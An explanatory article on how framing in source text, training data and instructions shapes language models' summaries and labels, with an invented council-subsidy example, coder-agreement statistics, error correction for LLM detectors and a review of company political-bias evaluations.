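# How language models carry framing from training text and source text into summaries and classifications

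## What framing is and where it can enter a model's output

Framing is the selection, emphasis and wording that favour one interpretation of a set of facts. A newspaper can accurately report a strike as a dispute over wages or as a disruption for commuters, and readers of the two versions may form different ideas of what happened and who should act. Researchers have studied framing in journalism and politics for about half a century. It is now also relevant to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people use them to summarise, classify, moderate and reword text that somebody else wrote. Each of these tasks involves choosing what to keep and what to call it.

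The sociologist Erving Goffman took the term "frame" from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson in his 1974 book *Frame Analysis*. Goffman meant something that people bring to a situation. *Methods of Analysis* (2019) quotes his phrase "schemata of interpretation", with which people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what they meet. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, applied the idea to texts and defined framing as selecting certain aspects of a situation and making them "more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, than the rest. A writer can do this through placement, repetition or a familiar symbol. The selection promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy, and sometimes all four. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause,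 atheistic aggression as the wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy. Omissions can matter as much as what a frame includes, because readers rarely supply a missing interpretation themselves.

### One decision, two articles

Take an invented city, Eastmere, whose council has voted to end a rent subsidy. Two local papers each run a short item.

> *The Ledger:* Property owners in Eastmere will escape a tax rise next year after the council voted 8–5 on Tuesday to end the city's rent subsidy. The decision saves $4.8 million a year and cancels a planned increase of about $40 on each of the city's 120,000 property-tax bills. The subsidy, worth an average of $210 a month to 1,900 households, stops on 1 July.

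> *The Courier:* About 1,900 households in Eastmere will lose an average of $210 a month in help with their rent from 1 July, after the council voted 8–5 on Tuesday to end the city's rent subsidy. The payments cost $4.8 million a year. Stopping them cancels a planned increase of about $40 on each of the city's 120,000 property-tax bills next year.

The two reports give the same figures, but the Ledger presents a tax rise as the problem and the vote as the remedy, while the Courier presents lost income as the problem and the vote as the cause. Neither reporter makes an open moral judgment, though the words "escape" and "lose" come close to one.

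Both items would also pass as objective reporting, since each includes the facts that matter to the other side. But Entman argued that a journalist can follow the rules of objectivity and still give one interpretation so much prominence that most readers never weigh another. The Ledger, for example, doesn't mention the 1,900 households until its last sentence.

### Emphasis, equivalence, error, valence and lean

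The two papers differ mostly in emphasis framing, which stresses different aspects of an issue. Equivalence framing presents the same fact in logically equivalent words, as when a reporter writes that two-thirds of voters support a policy or that one-third oppose it. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reviews the research literature that makes this distinction. Equivalence framing can also change the units. The Courier could have written that households will lose $2,520 a year, and the Ledger that each property owner will save 77 cents a week.

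The standard demonstration of equivalence framing is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Faced with this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the question instead said that 400 people would die under that option, only 22 percent chose it. For emphasis framing, Entman cites survey research on AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

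The two kinds of framing are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Brugman reports an objection from the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie that logically equivalent sentences can still convey different information, because a speaker who chooses to say "one-third oppose" hints at where they stand. Readers can draw the same inference from a model's wording, even though the model may have no stance. Most of what follows concerns emphasis framing, which also made up about nine in ten of the frames in the political experiments that Brugman and a colleague reviewed in 2018.

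Framing is separate from factual error, and a model can handle one well and the other badly. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) had a model produce 540 altered versions of 60 news articles. Each version kept every fact but changed the evaluative wording, the prominence of the actors or the order of information. Liu then asked three other models to rewrite each version with as little framing as possible. They scored about 0.84 out of 1 on preserving the facts but undid only 4 to 7 percent of the recorded framing edits.

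Researchers sometimes use "framing" to mean valence, or how favourable or unfavourable a text is towards a person, group or institution. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), a study of model-written summaries, counts a "framing change" whenever the text moves between positive, neutral and negative. Valence is useful to measure, but it misses other differences in framing. Neither Eastmere item praises or criticises the council, so a measure of valence towards the council would show no difference between them. Entman made the same complaint about human coders who count positive and negative terms without asking which ones stand out.

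Lean, the position of a text or model on a left-right scale, is coarser still. Many readers would probably place the Ledger to the right of the Courier on this story. That placement leaves out the order of the facts and the choice of verb, and a conservative paper in a district with many renters might well run the Courier's version.

### How a model comes to produce a summary or a label

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models learn to do this in stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet, filter out harmful material, delete duplicates and try to improve the coverage of different topics and sources. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the training procedure adjusts the strength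 of its internal connections when its predictions are wrong. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably carry out requests.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they don't. For mathematics and code, they can also reward answers that an automatic check confirms are correct. No such check can decide whether "ends" or "axes" is the right verb for a council vote, so a model's habits of wording depend on the example answers, the raters' preferences and any written guidelines the developer uses in training. Some developers also train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation, which can pass those habits on.

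After training, people direct the model with a prompt, which contains an instruction and usually the text to work on. The company that runs the service often puts a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before it. Older summarising software commonly copied whole sentences from the source, but a current model writes new ones, with new verbs, a new order and a new opening.

A language model can be used to classify text in two main ways. In the simpler one, a user lists the labels and their definitions in the prompt, where they can be read directly, and the model outputs one of the labels. In the other, developers train a model on texts that people have already labelled, and the resulting classifier returns only labels or scores. This classifier learns the definitions indirectly, from how the annotators sorted the examples, and someone who uses it years later may never see the guidelines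 that those annotators followed.

### Three places where framing can enter

Framing can reach a summary or label from the source text, from the model's learned tendencies, and from the instruction, including any label definitions.

Source framing is framing already present in the text that a model receives. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote five Chinese headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real and half invented, and asked four models to rate each event's severity on a five-point scale. Compared with a plain headline, emotional wording combined with an approximate number raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive wording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Adding the article's body reduced the severity bias by 54 to 80 percent but did not eliminate it in any of the models. The results show that source framing can change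 a model's judgment of the same event, but the whole effect can't be attributed to tone because the emotional headlines also made the number less precise.

A learned tendency is a preference for certain wordings or judgments that a model acquired in training and applies to any input. Entman located frames in culture as well as in texts, and defined culture as the stock of frames that people commonly invoke. A pretraining corpus is something like a written record of that stock that heavily over-represents the groups who publish most. If most articles in the corpus about ended subsidies focus on the people who lost them, a model may tend to do the same when it summarises the Ledger. Most of the evidence that training text has such effects comes from models' answers to open questions, and researchers have studied summaries and labels much less.

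Developers also shape learned tendencies on purpose. *Claude's constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, plays a central part in training. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for responses that fit a list of written traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also wants the model to use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones where possible. These aims are sensible for a chatbot that answers political questions, but a model that has learned to avoid sounding conservative or liberal may also remove the slant from an article it summarises, even when the reader needs to know about it.

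OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, applies more directly to summarising. It says the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and that selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints can be forms of steering. On sensitive topics, it also tells the assistant to avoid subjective terms unless it quotes them directly or cites a specific source. Under that rule, a summary could use a loaded word from the Ledger if it attributed the word to the Ledger.

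The instruction is the easiest of the three to overlook. "Summarise what this means for taxpayers" will produce something like the Ledger's version from either article, and the reader may never see the request. Smaller differences in wording can matter too. *DeFrame* (2026), a fairness study, found that phrasing a question positively or negatively substantially changed the measured bias in the responses. In *FramingQA* (2026), which tested question answering in law, medicine and finance along with simulated robot instructions, models that answered a question correctly could fail when its framing or phrasing changed. Neither study tested summaries. Businesses that build products on a model also write instructions. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

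The three can produce identical sentences. To tell them apart, researchers use a paired test, which compares the outputs for two inputs that differ in only one respect. For example, they might give the model both Eastmere articles with the same instruction, or the same article with two different instructions.

### Four summaries and two labels

Suppose a model receives the Ledger's item and a request for a one-sentence summary. Here are four possible results.

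| What happens to the framing | Summary |
|---|---|
| Carried over | Eastmere property owners escape a tax rise next year as the council ends a $4.8 million rent subsidy. |
| Flattened | Eastmere's council voted 8–5 to end the city's rent subsidy, a change with effects for both taxpayers and tenants. |
| Added | Eastmere's council pulls a lifeline from 1,900 renting households. |
| Attributed | The Ledger presents the end of Eastmere's rent subsidy as relief for property owners, who avoid a $40 tax rise; 1,900 households lose about $210 a month. |

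The carried-over version repeats the Ledger's angle, and even its verb, as fact. Flattening, the loss of source framing, is less safe than it looks, because the phrase "effects for both" treats $40 a year and $210 a month as comparable and the reader never learns that the Ledger took an angle. The word "lifeline" in the added version has no basis in the article. If the Courier's item had been the input, most of that sentence would count as carried over and only "lifeline" would be new, so sorting a summary into these categories requires the source. The attributed version tells the reader whose angle it is and gives enough of the other facts to see past it.

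The same choice arises with labels, which may be only two words long. Suppose an archive uses a model to sort local news by topic. Both Eastmere articles fit "budget reform", because the council changed its spending, and "welfare cut", because payments to households stop. "Reform" suggests an improvement and draws attention to the city's accounts, while "cut" suggests a loss and draws attention to the tenants. If the archive's list contains only "budget reform", even the Courier's story goes under it, and a researcher who later counts welfare cuts in Eastmere will find none. The framing then comes from whoever drew up the list, regardless of the model's tendencies. If the list contains both labels, their definitions may determine which one the model chooses. If they don't, the source's framing or a learned tendency will.

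*Prologue--Framing public life* argues that labelling an issue and reducing it to a simple theme is not straightforward. Entman reports the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a frame gains great power once a term for it, such as "affirmative action", becomes standard, because anyone who uses a different term risks losing credibility or not being understood.

### Whose framing, and whether it is marked

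Even a better model would have to make framing choices when it summarizes. The Ledger's item contains about nine separate facts, and a twenty-word summary has room for perhaps four, one of which has to come first. The model also has to choose the council, the property owners or the tenants as the subject of the sentence, and a verb that presents that subject more or less favorably. A longer summary can leave out fewer facts, but even a complete list has to put them in some order.

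There is also no agreed neutral version to measure against. Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition. Entman saw a similar difficulty in opinion polling. Identifying the public's "real" view from several differently framed questions would require rival elites and citizens to agree on which frame was the most accurate, fair and complete, and people who disagree about rent subsidies will not agree on that.

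So it is more useful to ask whose framing an output contains and whether the output attributes it to them. Attribution is a selection too, since somebody has to characterise the Ledger's angle and could get it wrong, but it gives the reader a claim to check against the article. The attributed summary is also the longest of the four, and attribution tends to be dropped when there is a word limit or a preference for brisk prose. Labels have no room for it. A spreadsheet cell that reads "welfare cut" cannot also hold "according to the Courier", so any note of whose framing it is has to go in the published definitions, which few people who use the counts will read.

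## How framing in a text is measured

To find out whether a summary carries over the Ledger's angle, a researcher has to describe the framing of the article and the summary in comparable terms. Every method loses some of the framing. A human coder with a detailed list of frames can record that an article presents a tax rise as the problem, while a left/centre/right label reduces the same article to one word. Human coding is the slowest method, but researchers check most of the others against it, so its weaknesses matter for those methods too.

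### Human coders and frame inventories

A human coder reads a text and records which frames it contains, choosing from a frame inventory, which is a fixed list of frames with definitions. The Media Frames Corpus is a widely used collection of news articles coded this way, on contested topics such as immigration, same-sex marriage and smoking. According to *Human Interest or Conflict?* (Alonso del Barrio, Tiel and Gatica-Perez, 2024), its annotators looked for 15 types of frame, marked the words that pointed to each one and chose a main frame for every article. The three researchers used a shorter list for their own work on Dutch television news: conflict, human interest, morality, economic consequences and attribution of responsibility.

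Lists like these fit any issue, so researchers can compare coverage of smoking with coverage of immigration. But they may not distinguish the Ledger item from the Courier item. Both report the economic consequences of a vote, one for property owners and the other for tenants, and a coder using the five-frame list could reasonably label both "economic".

An inventory of frames for a single issue can draw finer distinctions. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, developed one for US news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers read 100 articles closely and identified seven frames, such as "public health failure" and "racial disparities and stigmatizing name". For each frame, they specified the problem, cause, moral judgment and remedy from Entman's definition. They then coded 100 articles separately. Although they had written the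 definitions, they agreed only moderately until they discussed their differences and coded the articles again. Such discussions make the method reliable, but they take time, and two coders can persuade each other of a reading that few others would share.

### Cohen's kappa and the F1 score

Suppose a human coder finds a "lost income" frame in 20 of 100 articles about Eastmere. A model flags 25 articles, including 15 of those 20. The two agree on 85 articles, 15 that both flagged and 70 that neither did. Even a model that never flagged anything would agree with the human on 80.

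Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the human and the model flagged articles at random, at rates of 20 and 25 percent, they would both flag 5 percent and both leave 60 percent unflagged. Chance agreement is therefore 65 percent, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. A kappa of 0 means the coders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kunjar and colleagues follow a common convention that treats values above 0.6 as reasonably reliable.

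The F1 score ignores the articles that neither coder flagged. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of articles the model flagged that have the frame (15 of 25, or 0.60), and recall is the share of articles with the frame that the model flagged (15 of 20, or 0.75). F1 is therefore 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. Kunjar and colleagues take scores above 0.7 as a sign of good performance.

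Kappa and F1 don't measure whether a model's errors are concentrated in certain newspapers. A model that missed the frame only in conservative newspapers could have the same scores as one that missed it at random, but only the first would distort a comparison between newspapers.

### Trained classifiers and language models as coders

Kunjar and colleagues gave the same coding task to three trained classifiers and three generative language models. They trained the classifiers on another 400 coded articles. The classifiers were Naïve Bayes, which counts words and ignores their order, and BERT and DeBERTa, two smaller language models that take context into account but don't generate text. The generative models received only the codebook.

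| Coder | Agreement | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans, first round | 86% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Two humans, after discussion | 95% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| DeBERTa | 86% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| BERT | 85% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Naïve Bayes | 83% | 0.28 | 0.43 |

On average, Claude did slightly better than the humans did in their first round and much worse than they did in their second. Its scores varied widely between frames, with a kappa of 0.95 for racial disparities and the virus's name but 0.42 for epidemic preparedness. Its four lowest-scoring frames included the three that the humans had found hardest in their first round.

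The classifiers and the generative models also tended to make different errors. The classifiers did poorly on rare frames. BERT and Naïve Bayes did no better than chance on "global relations", which appeared in 10 percent of articles. But on the two most common frames, DeBERTa beat every generative model, including Claude. Llama and GPT-OSS often marked frames as present when they were absent, and Kunjar and colleagues suspect that generative models lean towards "yes" when asked whether a frame is present.

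These scores compare the models with one researcher's coding of 100 articles, only nine of which had the human-interest frame. The models are also dated, since developers have released much stronger ones since Claude Sonnet 4, itself a large advance on GPT-3.5. When Alonso del Barrio and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, it chose the same main frame as their single annotator for 483 of 1,000 items from one Dutch programme. A newer model will probably follow a codebook better, but it can't settle cases where careful readers could disagree about how a definition applies.

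Kunjar and colleagues also had a model write its own codebook. It produced 11 frames, which matched five of the seven human ones. One of the model's frames, "global health cooperation", had a similar name to the human frame "global relations". The model's frame was about obstacles to healthcare access around the world, while the human frame also covered calls to put national interests first. When the same model coded articles with each codebook, the labels differed. Two studies that report counts of similarly named frames may therefore have counted different things.

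Biased wording in single sentences is easier to detect than frames. *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2025) compared models' labels for such wording with human labels. It used a correlation score (MCC) that runs from −1 to 1 and, unlike F1, also counts sentences that the model correctly left unflagged. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.68 with no examples and 0.83 with two examples and explanations. GPT-4 had written those explanations, which may have raised the second score. GPT-3.5 scored between 0.51 and 0.66.

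Horych and colleagues then had three smaller open models label tens of thousands of sentences and trained a classifier on their majority vote. On one test set, it nearly matched a classifier trained on about 3,000 human labels (MCC of 0.66 against 0.68). On a second set, which was new to both classifiers, both scored poorly, with an F1 of about 0.25. Fewer than one in five of the sentences they flagged counted as biased. One reason was that both often flagged sentences that slant a story through the information they include. Horych and colleagues had counted these as unbiased because this test was only about wording.

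They also tested how the classifiers responded to small edits. Inserting words such as "shockingly" and "outrageous" into neutral sentences should change the label to "biased". It did so in 66 percent of cases for the classifier trained on model-made labels, but in only 41 percent for the one trained on human labels. Replacing one minority with another should not change the label, but it did in about 15 percent of cases for the first classifier and 10 percent for the second. A classifier with this fault would find different amounts of bias in two articles that differ only in the group they are about.

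### Left, centre and right

A lean label places an article or a whole outlet at one of a few positions on a political scale. Companies such as AllSides and Ad Fontes Media publish such ratings for news outlets, and researchers often apply an outlet's rating to everything it publishes. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Media Bias Detector* that these ratings hide variation within an outlet. In their data, the New York Times leaned left on the environment and was roughly neutral on technology.

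Labelling each article avoids that problem, but doesn't show which features of the article led to the label. Chatterjee (2026, *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*) studied 9,830 news articles that AllSides' experts had individually labelled left, centre or right. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B labelled the same articles without seeing examples and reached average F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.55 against the experts' labels. GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on expert labels reached 0.72.

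Chatterjee then asked how much an article's sentiment towards a topic, such as Donald Trump or healthcare, shifts the left/centre/right label it receives. Llama's sentiment scores for the articles stayed the same throughout, so only the source of the labels varied. The method, double machine learning, predicts both the sentiment and the label from the topics an article covers. It then relates the part of the sentiment that the topics don't predict to the part of the label that they don't predict.

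Sentiment towards six topics had a clear effect on the labels, in the same direction whoever did the labelling. Warmer coverage of Trump or the Republican Party went with labels further to the right, while warmer coverage of Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, the Democratic Party or healthcare went with labels further to the left. When sentiment towards Trump rose by one standard deviation, the experts' labels moved right by 0.043 of a category and Llama's by 0.106, about two and a half times as far. After further training to imitate the experts, GPT-4o-mini's labels moved by 0.045. Models without this training apparently treat praise and blame as a stronger sign of ideology than the experts do, which makes them more likely to mislabel a fair-minded article that is hard on one politician.

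The causal claim in the title has weaker support than this comparison. Chatterjee didn't control for the outlet, and a conservative outlet may both praise Trump and earn its "right" label for other reasons. No human checked the sentiment scores, and Llama produced both those scores and one set of the labels, which could have inflated its result. That overlap can't fully explain Llama's larger effects, because GPT-4o-mini wasn't used for the sentiment scores and, before its extra training, also showed larger effects than the experts.

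### Valence scores and the Media Bias Detector

A valence score rates how negative or positive a text is, either overall or towards a named target. An overall score is easy to misread as a measure of political lean, because a gloomy article about the economy may hurt whichever party is in power. Haider and colleagues therefore measure tone and lean separately in the Media Bias Detector, a system that tracks news homepages.

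Haider and colleagues' system visits 21 news sites five times a day, collects the 30 most prominent articles on each, and currently labels 20 of them. GPT-4o receives each article without information about the publisher or its history. It writes a short analysis of the political lean and then gives a score from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). A second prompt does the same for tone. Other prompts label each sentence as fact, opinion or quotation, note which party it mentions and record who is quoted. The system also groups articles about the same event and, within them, sentences that state the same fact, so a user can see which outlets left a fact out. This grouping comes closer to measuring emphasis framing than either score does. Haider and colleagues decline to calculate a "bias score" because it would require an unbiased version of the news for comparison.

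Three doctoral students in communication rated 50 articles to check the two scores. Their ratings of lean correlated with one another at 0.76 on average, and GPT-4o's correlated with theirs at 0.80. For tone, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.79. The model was also consistent, giving 35 of 50 articles the same lean score in all five runs. For single sentences, agreement on tone was only moderate, both among the humans (a kappa of 0.49) and between the humans and the model (0.51). Haider and colleagues don't score the lean of sentences because those ratings looked unreliable.

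This is good evidence that GPT-4o ranks articles much as informed readers do. It is weaker evidence that the scores are unbiased, because the correlation would still be 0.80 if GPT-4o placed every article one point too far to the left. Haider and colleagues also chose the 50 articles to cover the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than on an ordinary day's news, where more articles sit near the middle. They correctly argue that random mistakes even out over thousands of articles, but averaging would not remove a bias that the scores share.

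Comparing lean scores within the system is safer, because a constant tilt in GPT-4o would affect both scores and largely cancel out. For example, headlines leaned slightly more Republican than the articles beneath them, most clearly in business news, though the two had about the same tone on average.

### Paired tests

Paired tests compare a model's outputs on two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as the named party or author. If the label changes, the name caused the change, so tests of labels need no frame inventory or judge. With summaries, someone still has to decide whether two differently worded texts differ in framing.

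A paired test fails when the inputs differ in more than the intended respect. Zhou and Zhang's emotional headlines, for example, also made the number vaguer. A result of no difference can also mislead. If a model turned both the Ledger's and the Courier's items into the same story about relief for taxpayers, a paired test would find no difference, even though the model had replaced the Courier's framing with another.

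### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

Many studies report a percentage, such as the share of summaries that contain added framing. If the detector is a classifier or language model, its mistakes affect that percentage. Researchers can correct for them if they know two rates from a sample that people have coded. The detection rate s is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of clean texts that it flags.

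Call the true share p. The detector flags a fraction s of the true cases and a fraction f of the rest, so the observed share is q = s × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the Eastmere example, the model detected 15 of the 20 true cases (s = 0.75) and wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 clean articles (f = 0.125), so it flagged 25 percent of all articles. The formula corrects this to 20 percent, which is the true share.

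For a detector with s = 0.80 and f = 0.15, the corrected rate for an observed 45 percent is 46 percent, because missed cases and false alarms nearly balance. For an observed 30 percent, it is 23 percent. If the two figures belong to two summarising models, the correction widens the gap between them from 15 points to 23. So when the detector has the same error rates on both models, the uncorrected figures make the models look more alike than they are.

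The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f. If the false-alarm rate of 0.15 comes from 100 clean texts, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.08 and 0.22, and the corrected 23 percent could be anything from 14 to 31 percent. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *No Big Deal*, apply general corrections for misclassification to yes-or-no labels from language models. Two newer methods, DSL and PPI++, also use a small set of human labels to correct estimates from a larger set of machine labels. *Debiasing LLM Annotations in Low-Sample Regimes*, a thesis, tests both with only 20 to 200 human labels. Some detectors are poor enough to make any correction fragile. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, a test of three models on civic discussion, Mistral's false-alarm rate for hate speech was 0.60.

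The formula gives wrong estimates when the detector's error rates differ between systems. Suppose two summarising models both add framing in 20 percent of their summaries, but the second has a florid style that raises the detector's false-alarm rate from 0.15 to 0.30. The detector flags 28 percent of the first model's summaries and 40 percent of the second's. Correcting both with f = 0.15 gives 20 and 38 percent, even though the two models add framing equally often.

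Something similar happened when Anthropic used Claude and GPT-5 to grade several companies' models for political even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Estimating s and f separately for each system fixes this problem but multiplies the amount of human coding needed. The same problem arises when comparing summaries with their sources, because a detector checked only on newspaper prose may have different error rates on a model's prose.

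### When the judge shares the framing

Another problem is that an LLM judge learned what neutral wording looks like from much the same kind of text as the models it scores. If that text usually called benefit cuts "reform", a summarising model may write "reform", and the judge may give the summary a good score because it also treats the word as neutral. There is some evidence for this concern. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024) found that models' own political biases affected how they labelled texts as left, centre or right.

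Comparing the judge's labels with people's on a random sample is the best available check, but people have political leanings too. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* treated human labels as unbiased and listed that assumption among its limitations. A panel of both conservatives and liberals, with separate results for each group, would at least show which group's idea of neutral is closer to the judge's labels. The people also need to label the texts without seeing the judge's answer, since it is easier to accept a plausible label than to reach it independently. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), an earlier paper on the design of Haider and colleagues' system, describes having people check GPT's labels instead of producing their own. The three students in the 2026 study coded the articles independently.

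A second option is to use several judges. In Anthropic's even-handedness test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. The result therefore didn't depend much on which company's model did the grading, but the models weren't necessarily more accurate than the people, because models trained on overlapping text can make the same mistake. In Horych and colleagues' work, voting helped only a little. The majority of three models scored 0.64 on the correlation measure, compared with 0.61 for the best single model.

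Paired tests remove some of the error from a biased judge. If a judge scores conservative wording a little too harshly, the error largely cancels when the judge compares two models' summaries of the Ledger's article. It doesn't cancel when the judge compares a summary of the Ledger's article with a summary of the Courier's, because the error affects mainly one of them. Studies of left and right source framing need comparisons between sources, so they depend most on human checks.

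### What the companies' own tests cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias that use LLM judges, and both mainly test chat answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that range from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Of these, one-sided coverage is closest to framing as selection and emphasis.

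By this measure, the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier ones. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses in actual use show signs of political bias. OpenAI attributes this low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. Because the figure covers all responses, it is weak evidence of how often a political answer is biased.

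Anthropic's November 2025 test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for help from opposing political positions, such as a persuasive essay for each side. The main score measures whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and quality of evidence. Two other measures count refusals and answers that acknowledge the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and the even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic has continued to cover the subject in later safety reports, including one from June 2026 that has a section on political bias and even-handedness.

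Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's 2025 test reports results for summaries or classifications. OpenAI's test consists of questions and excludes behaviour tied to web search, where a model has to condense other people's writing. Anthropic names tasks including essays, stories, jokes and analysis of evidence, but not summarising or classifying a text that the user supplies. A model could do well on both tests and still state as fact that Eastmere's property owners will "escape" a tax rise. Evidence on summaries has to come from other work, such as the FIFO benchmark, which tests for framing that summaries add, and a study that tested nine models on news.

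## How framing in training text reaches a model's outputs

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, including whether a writer chooses "reform" or "cut". Pretraining doesn't measure whether a word favours one side. If writers in the corpus mostly use one of the two words, a model that predicts them well will favour that word too.

### From word counts to a choice of word

At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. (The units are often shorter than words, but the arithmetic is the same.) The prediction loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next:

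L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of words, and p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) is the probability of word t given the words before it. Training adjusts the model to minimize L.

Suppose that 70 percent of the corpus's passages about ended subsidies have "reform" at a certain point and 30 percent have "cut". If the model gives "reform" a probability of q, its average loss at that point is

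L(q) = −0.7 × ln q − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.69 when q is 0.5, 0.61 when q is 0.7 and 0.76 when q is 0.9. At q = 1 it is infinite, because the model would give zero probability to a word that appears in 30 percent of the passages. The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, so the best predictor has the same split as the corpus.

But a summary can use only one word or the other. If the software always picks the most likely word, it prints "reform" every time, and a 70–30 split in the corpus becomes 100–0 in the output. Drawing words at random according to their probabilities would preserve the split. Many systems use a setting called temperature to get a result in between. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so "reform" appears about 84 percent of the time.

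No corpus covers Eastmere's rent subsidy, but a model would still favour some framings of it over others because it generalises from text about other councils and payments. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, explains that a model can link two terms that rarely occur together if both often occur near a third. His example is *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae, which are linked through the word "outnumbered".

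The frequency of words in training text matters less when a question has a right answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes small models that learned to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training they chose between the names by frequency, later by position in the question, and finally by which answer was correct. Neither "reform" nor "cut" is the factually correct word for a council vote, so a model can choose between them only by frequency and context.

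### What a source text changes

When a model summarises an article, it predicts each word from both the instruction and the article, so the article changes the odds of each word. Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture of this. The new odds of "reform" over "cut" are the corpus odds, 7 to 3, multiplied by how much more likely an article of this kind is to go with "reform" than with "cut". The multipliers below are invented.

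| Article in the prompt | Odds of "reform" | Probability of "reform" | Likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 0.70 | reform |
| Focus on taxpayers, like the Ledger's | × 3 | 0.88 | reform |
| Slight focus on tenants | ÷ 2 | 0.54 | reform |
| Strong focus on tenants, like the Courier's | ÷ 6 | 0.28 | cut |

If the article focuses slightly on tenants, "cut" becomes more likely, but a model that always picks the most likely word still writes "reform". The model's learned tendency then adds framing to the summary. Real models don't calculate in these steps, and an article that contains the word "cut" would probably have a larger effect, since models often reuse words from the prompt.

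Under Resnik's first definition, a model is more biased the less its output depends on its input. Bias is 1 / D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities with the input differ from those without it. In the table, the strongly tenant-focused article gives a bias of about 2.7 and the slightly tenant-focused one about 17. Resnik points out that bias in this sense can be harmless. Reducing it can even cause a problem in summaries, because a model that follows each article very closely will carry over more of the article's framing unless it also attributes that framing to the article.

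### Chinese state media in training text

The most extensive evidence that real training text shapes a model's answers comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). The paper reports six studies, mostly on China, of whether government control of the media affects models through their training data. The researchers started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. They added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both collections "state-coordinated media".

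They first looked for this material in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from web crawls. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with the state-coordinated articles, counting a match when enough five-word sequences overlapped. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the name. Two research assistants who checked a sample judged that at least 86 percent of the pairs just above the threshold for a match involved copying.

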